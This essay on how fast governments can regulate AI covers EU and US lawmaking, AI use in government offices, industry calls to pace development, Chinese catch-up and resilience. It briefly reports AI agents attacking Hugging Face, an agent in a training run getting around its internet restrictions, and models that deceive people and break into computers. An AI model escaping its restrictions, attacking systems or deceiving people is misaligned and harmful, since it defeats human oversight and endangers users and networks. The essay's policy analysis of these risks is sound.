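Legislatures can also set a law's aims and leave an agency to fill in and update the details. This partly answers the worry that the EU's AI Act will be difficult to amend. The Commission can change the amount of computing power above which a model faces extra duties, and can add to the list of high-risk uses. Parliament and the member states normally have three months to object. The Commission could not move the law's deadlines on its own. That took an amending law, which was in force about eight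 months after the Commission proposed it, compared with 39 months for the original. The amendment postponed duties, though, and companies resist that less than new duties.

Delegation is riskier in the United States. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, so Congress would have to grant powers over AI explicitly. Without an explicit grant, an agency's authority can be disputed, even by its own leaders. The SEC's new leaders now argue that the agency never had the authority to adopt its climate rule. An agency that writes detailed rules also depends on the companies it regulates for much of its information, and it gets less public scrutiny than a legislature.

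Members of Congress have begun to propose bills that combine emergency powers with delegation. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The strictest, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, has two Democratic sponsors and one Republican. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast a company's models improve or how many resources go into them. Officials could also require people to keep overseeing AI research, which would in effect let them ban fully automated research.

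Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem. If Congress passed the bill in July 2027, matching the nuclear pace, most of it would apply from January 2029. The EU had to postpone its high-risk duties because the technical standards were late, so a shorter delay might not help. The more serious weakness is that for up to 18 months the secretary could stop a model but would probably lack the evaluators needed to judge whether it should be stopped.

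### AI in government offices

MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to remove procurement and privacy rules that make it hard for officials to use advanced AI. They argue that officials also need time to learn to trust it. The results so far are mixed.

British civil servants have tested an AI tool called Consult that sorts the public's responses to government proposals. In 2025 the government reported that Consult had sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. A similar tool could help American agencies sort the tens of thousands of comments they receive on their climate proposals.

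Tests of general office assistants have been less convincing. About 20,000 British civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot in late 2024 and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. But the Department for Business and Trade ran its own trial in the same months and found no good evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive. Copilot users were quicker at summarising documents and writing emails, but slower and less accurate at analysing data in spreadsheets.

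Mistakes matter more when AI helps make decisions about people or money. In 2025 an engineer working for the US government used AI to pick Department of Veterans Affairs contracts to cancel. ProPublica obtained the code and found that the software read only the beginning of each contract and valued about 1,100 of them at $34 million each, when some were worth only thousands. Earlier, the Dutch tax authority used software to choose which parents to investigate for childcare-benefit fraud, and the software counted not being Dutch as a sign of risk. The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

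Some agencies also want AI to write rules. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini draft regulations, and that its chief lawyer had told staff the rules only had to be good enough. A government that relied on AI this way would depend on the companies it was trying to regulate. Companies can also use AI to flood an agency with comments as easily as the agency can use it to read them.

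Even accurate AI can shorten only the steps it performs. Suppose drafting and reading comments took eight of the 39 months the EU spent on its AI Act. If AI had made that work ten times as fast, the law would still have taken about 32 months, because the rest of the time went on negotiation, votes and waiting. AI would probably save more time for inspectors than for legislators, since inspectors have more to read and fewer people to persuade. But neither the British trials nor the American projects measured how much faster AI makes inspections.

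### Requests to slow down

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier." The signatories included senior executives (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They asked the US government to help develop, through "an international effort," the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

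Altman soon said companies might have to control the pace of development so that society had time to "harden" against new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), saying companies must slow down now. He thought "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to make their systems do what people intend. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over computers across the whole internet.

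Amodei, who did not sign the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, says a pause made little sense then because nobody could have used the time well. He compares studying the weak models of 2023 to learn how powerful ones might misbehave to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and break into computers, so researchers can learn from them. This is a good reason for companies to want more time. But governments might not use the time well, since they were slow to act on climate change even with decades to do so.

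Companies' pauses have lasted only weeks. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* (The Indian Express) reports that OpenAI stopped training its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, for a little over two weeks. It paused again in late September after an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its behaviour. Amodei called this "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Gaining one year would take almost nine six-week delays.

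Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the state of the art before using it in research to make later models more capable. If it trained such a model every three months, it would lose at most eight weeks of research a year, or about 15%. The real loss would be much smaller because researchers could keep using the previous model. Lotz says Amodei describes the waiting period as a small first step.

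A voluntary delay by one company does little to postpone transformative AI if its competitors carry on. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants companies to agree on common standards while they wait for laws, because AI is advancing so fast. But he says some kinds of coordination are legally difficult without government support. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes legislation that would include speed limits to stop AI from improving itself without people. Amodei still considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable.

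President Trump said in September that the United States would not slow down AI development. The Associated Press reports that he prefers "self-policing" by the industry. With Democrats in control of Congress from January, lawmakers could still pass a law limiting the pace of development, but overriding his veto would take many Republican votes.

### Whether China would catch up

The main objection to an American slowdown is that China would overtake the United States. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December 2026, argues that this is less likely than many people think, because Chinese companies rely on American progress. They train their models on the outputs of American ones, copy proven techniques, and buy training data more cheaply once it is a few months old. Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months, judging by release dates.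 Without this help, the gap might be 13 or 14 months.

The effect of a slowdown depends on what companies slow. If American companies kept finished models private for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have older models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. But this would not slow research inside American companies, so it would not delay the superhuman AI researcher. Limiting computing power would delay it, but would also shorten the American lead. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. Based on past trends, that should give them a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. On that rough assumption, halving American companies' computing power would shorten their lead by about three months.

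These figures involve a lot of guesswork. ChinaTalk notes that there is little good evidence on how much Chinese companies gain by copying, and American companies have recently made copying harder. But if the argument is right, the United States could limit its own companies without first reaching an agreement with China. That could be much faster, because in the earlier cases governments adopted rules at home many years before they agreed on international ones.

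Biologists paused their riskiest DNA experiments in 1974 and agreed on safety precautions in only seven months, because almost all of them took part in the pause, depended on the same funders and had no rivals who would gain by continuing. AI companies are more like the nuclear powers, whose pause in testing collapsed after three years, before they had agreed on a treaty.

### What one or two years would buy

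An extra year or two would help most if transformative AI is close. The table shows what a delay would change, assuming that governments move at the nuclear pace from July 2026 and that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive in December 2027 without a slowdown. The last column assumes that Congress passes the SAFE AI Act in July 2027.

| Slowdown | Arrival | Finished at the nuclear pace | SAFE AI Act's main measures |
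|---|---|---|---|
| None | December 2027 | Law and, barely, agency | 13 months late |
| One year | December 2028 | Law, agency, defence reorganisation | One month late |
| Two years | December 2029 | Law, agency, defence reorganisation | In force for 11 months |

The second year would include no further nuclear milestones, because the next one, a new military doctrine, would not come until March 2031. But it would give the new agency time to hire and train people, and it determines whether the bill's main measures take effect before or after the AI they are supposed to control arrives.

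A slowdown of one or two years could give institutions time for national rules, but not for the kind of international control that took decades after 1945. Even if transformative AI arrived two years after the Metaculus date of October 2032, an international agency would still come almost four years too late, and the treaties would come much later than that.

### The case against haste

Amodei accepts that slow lawmaking is often good, because governments have grave powers and should not use them hastily. The secrecy clauses of the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed within a year of Hiroshima, caused years of trouble. Lawmakers in a hurry have fewer chances to hear from people outside government and the industry. A rushed AI law could easily favour the large companies that have lawyers ready to help draft it.

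Lawmakers could limit the damage from laws passed quickly by making them easy to undo, as well as by writing fewer of them. An expiry date alone may not be enough, since Congress repeatedly extended expiring parts of the Patriot Act. The power to halt a dangerous AI model does less lasting damage if each order expires quickly, a court can review it and officials have to publish their reasons.

Institutions could also depend less on predicting AI's dangers by building general-purpose resilience, which is society's ability to withstand and recover from many kinds of shock. The Centre for Future Generations recommends adaptive defences, including for schools, labour markets and computer networks, over relying only on controlling who can use powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour resilience, because it is useful whether AI progress is fast or slow.

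Resilience can be cheap, but people often neglect it. Microsoft had published a fix two months before the WannaCry attack, but many hospitals had not installed it, and the attack cost the health service £92 million. Unemployment insurance is a better example of resilience. Under a 1970 American law, people can automatically receive benefits for longer in states where unemployment has risen sharply. The extension would work the same way if AI caused the job losses. In July 2026 more than 200 economists, AI researchers, executives and others urged governments to prepare immediately for a change that could be bigger and faster than the Industrial Revolution, according to CMS's *'We Must Act Now'* (2026). Benefits that expand automatically are one way to prepare without knowing which jobs will be lost.

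Resilience takes time to build, however, because hospitals, schools and employers have to change their routines, and routines were the slowest to change in both historical cases. Resilience also depends on people being able to recover after something goes wrong. Backups and prompt software updates would help a hospital survive another ransomware attack like WannaCry. They would help much less if a company lost control of AI that could find new software flaws faster than anyone could fix them.
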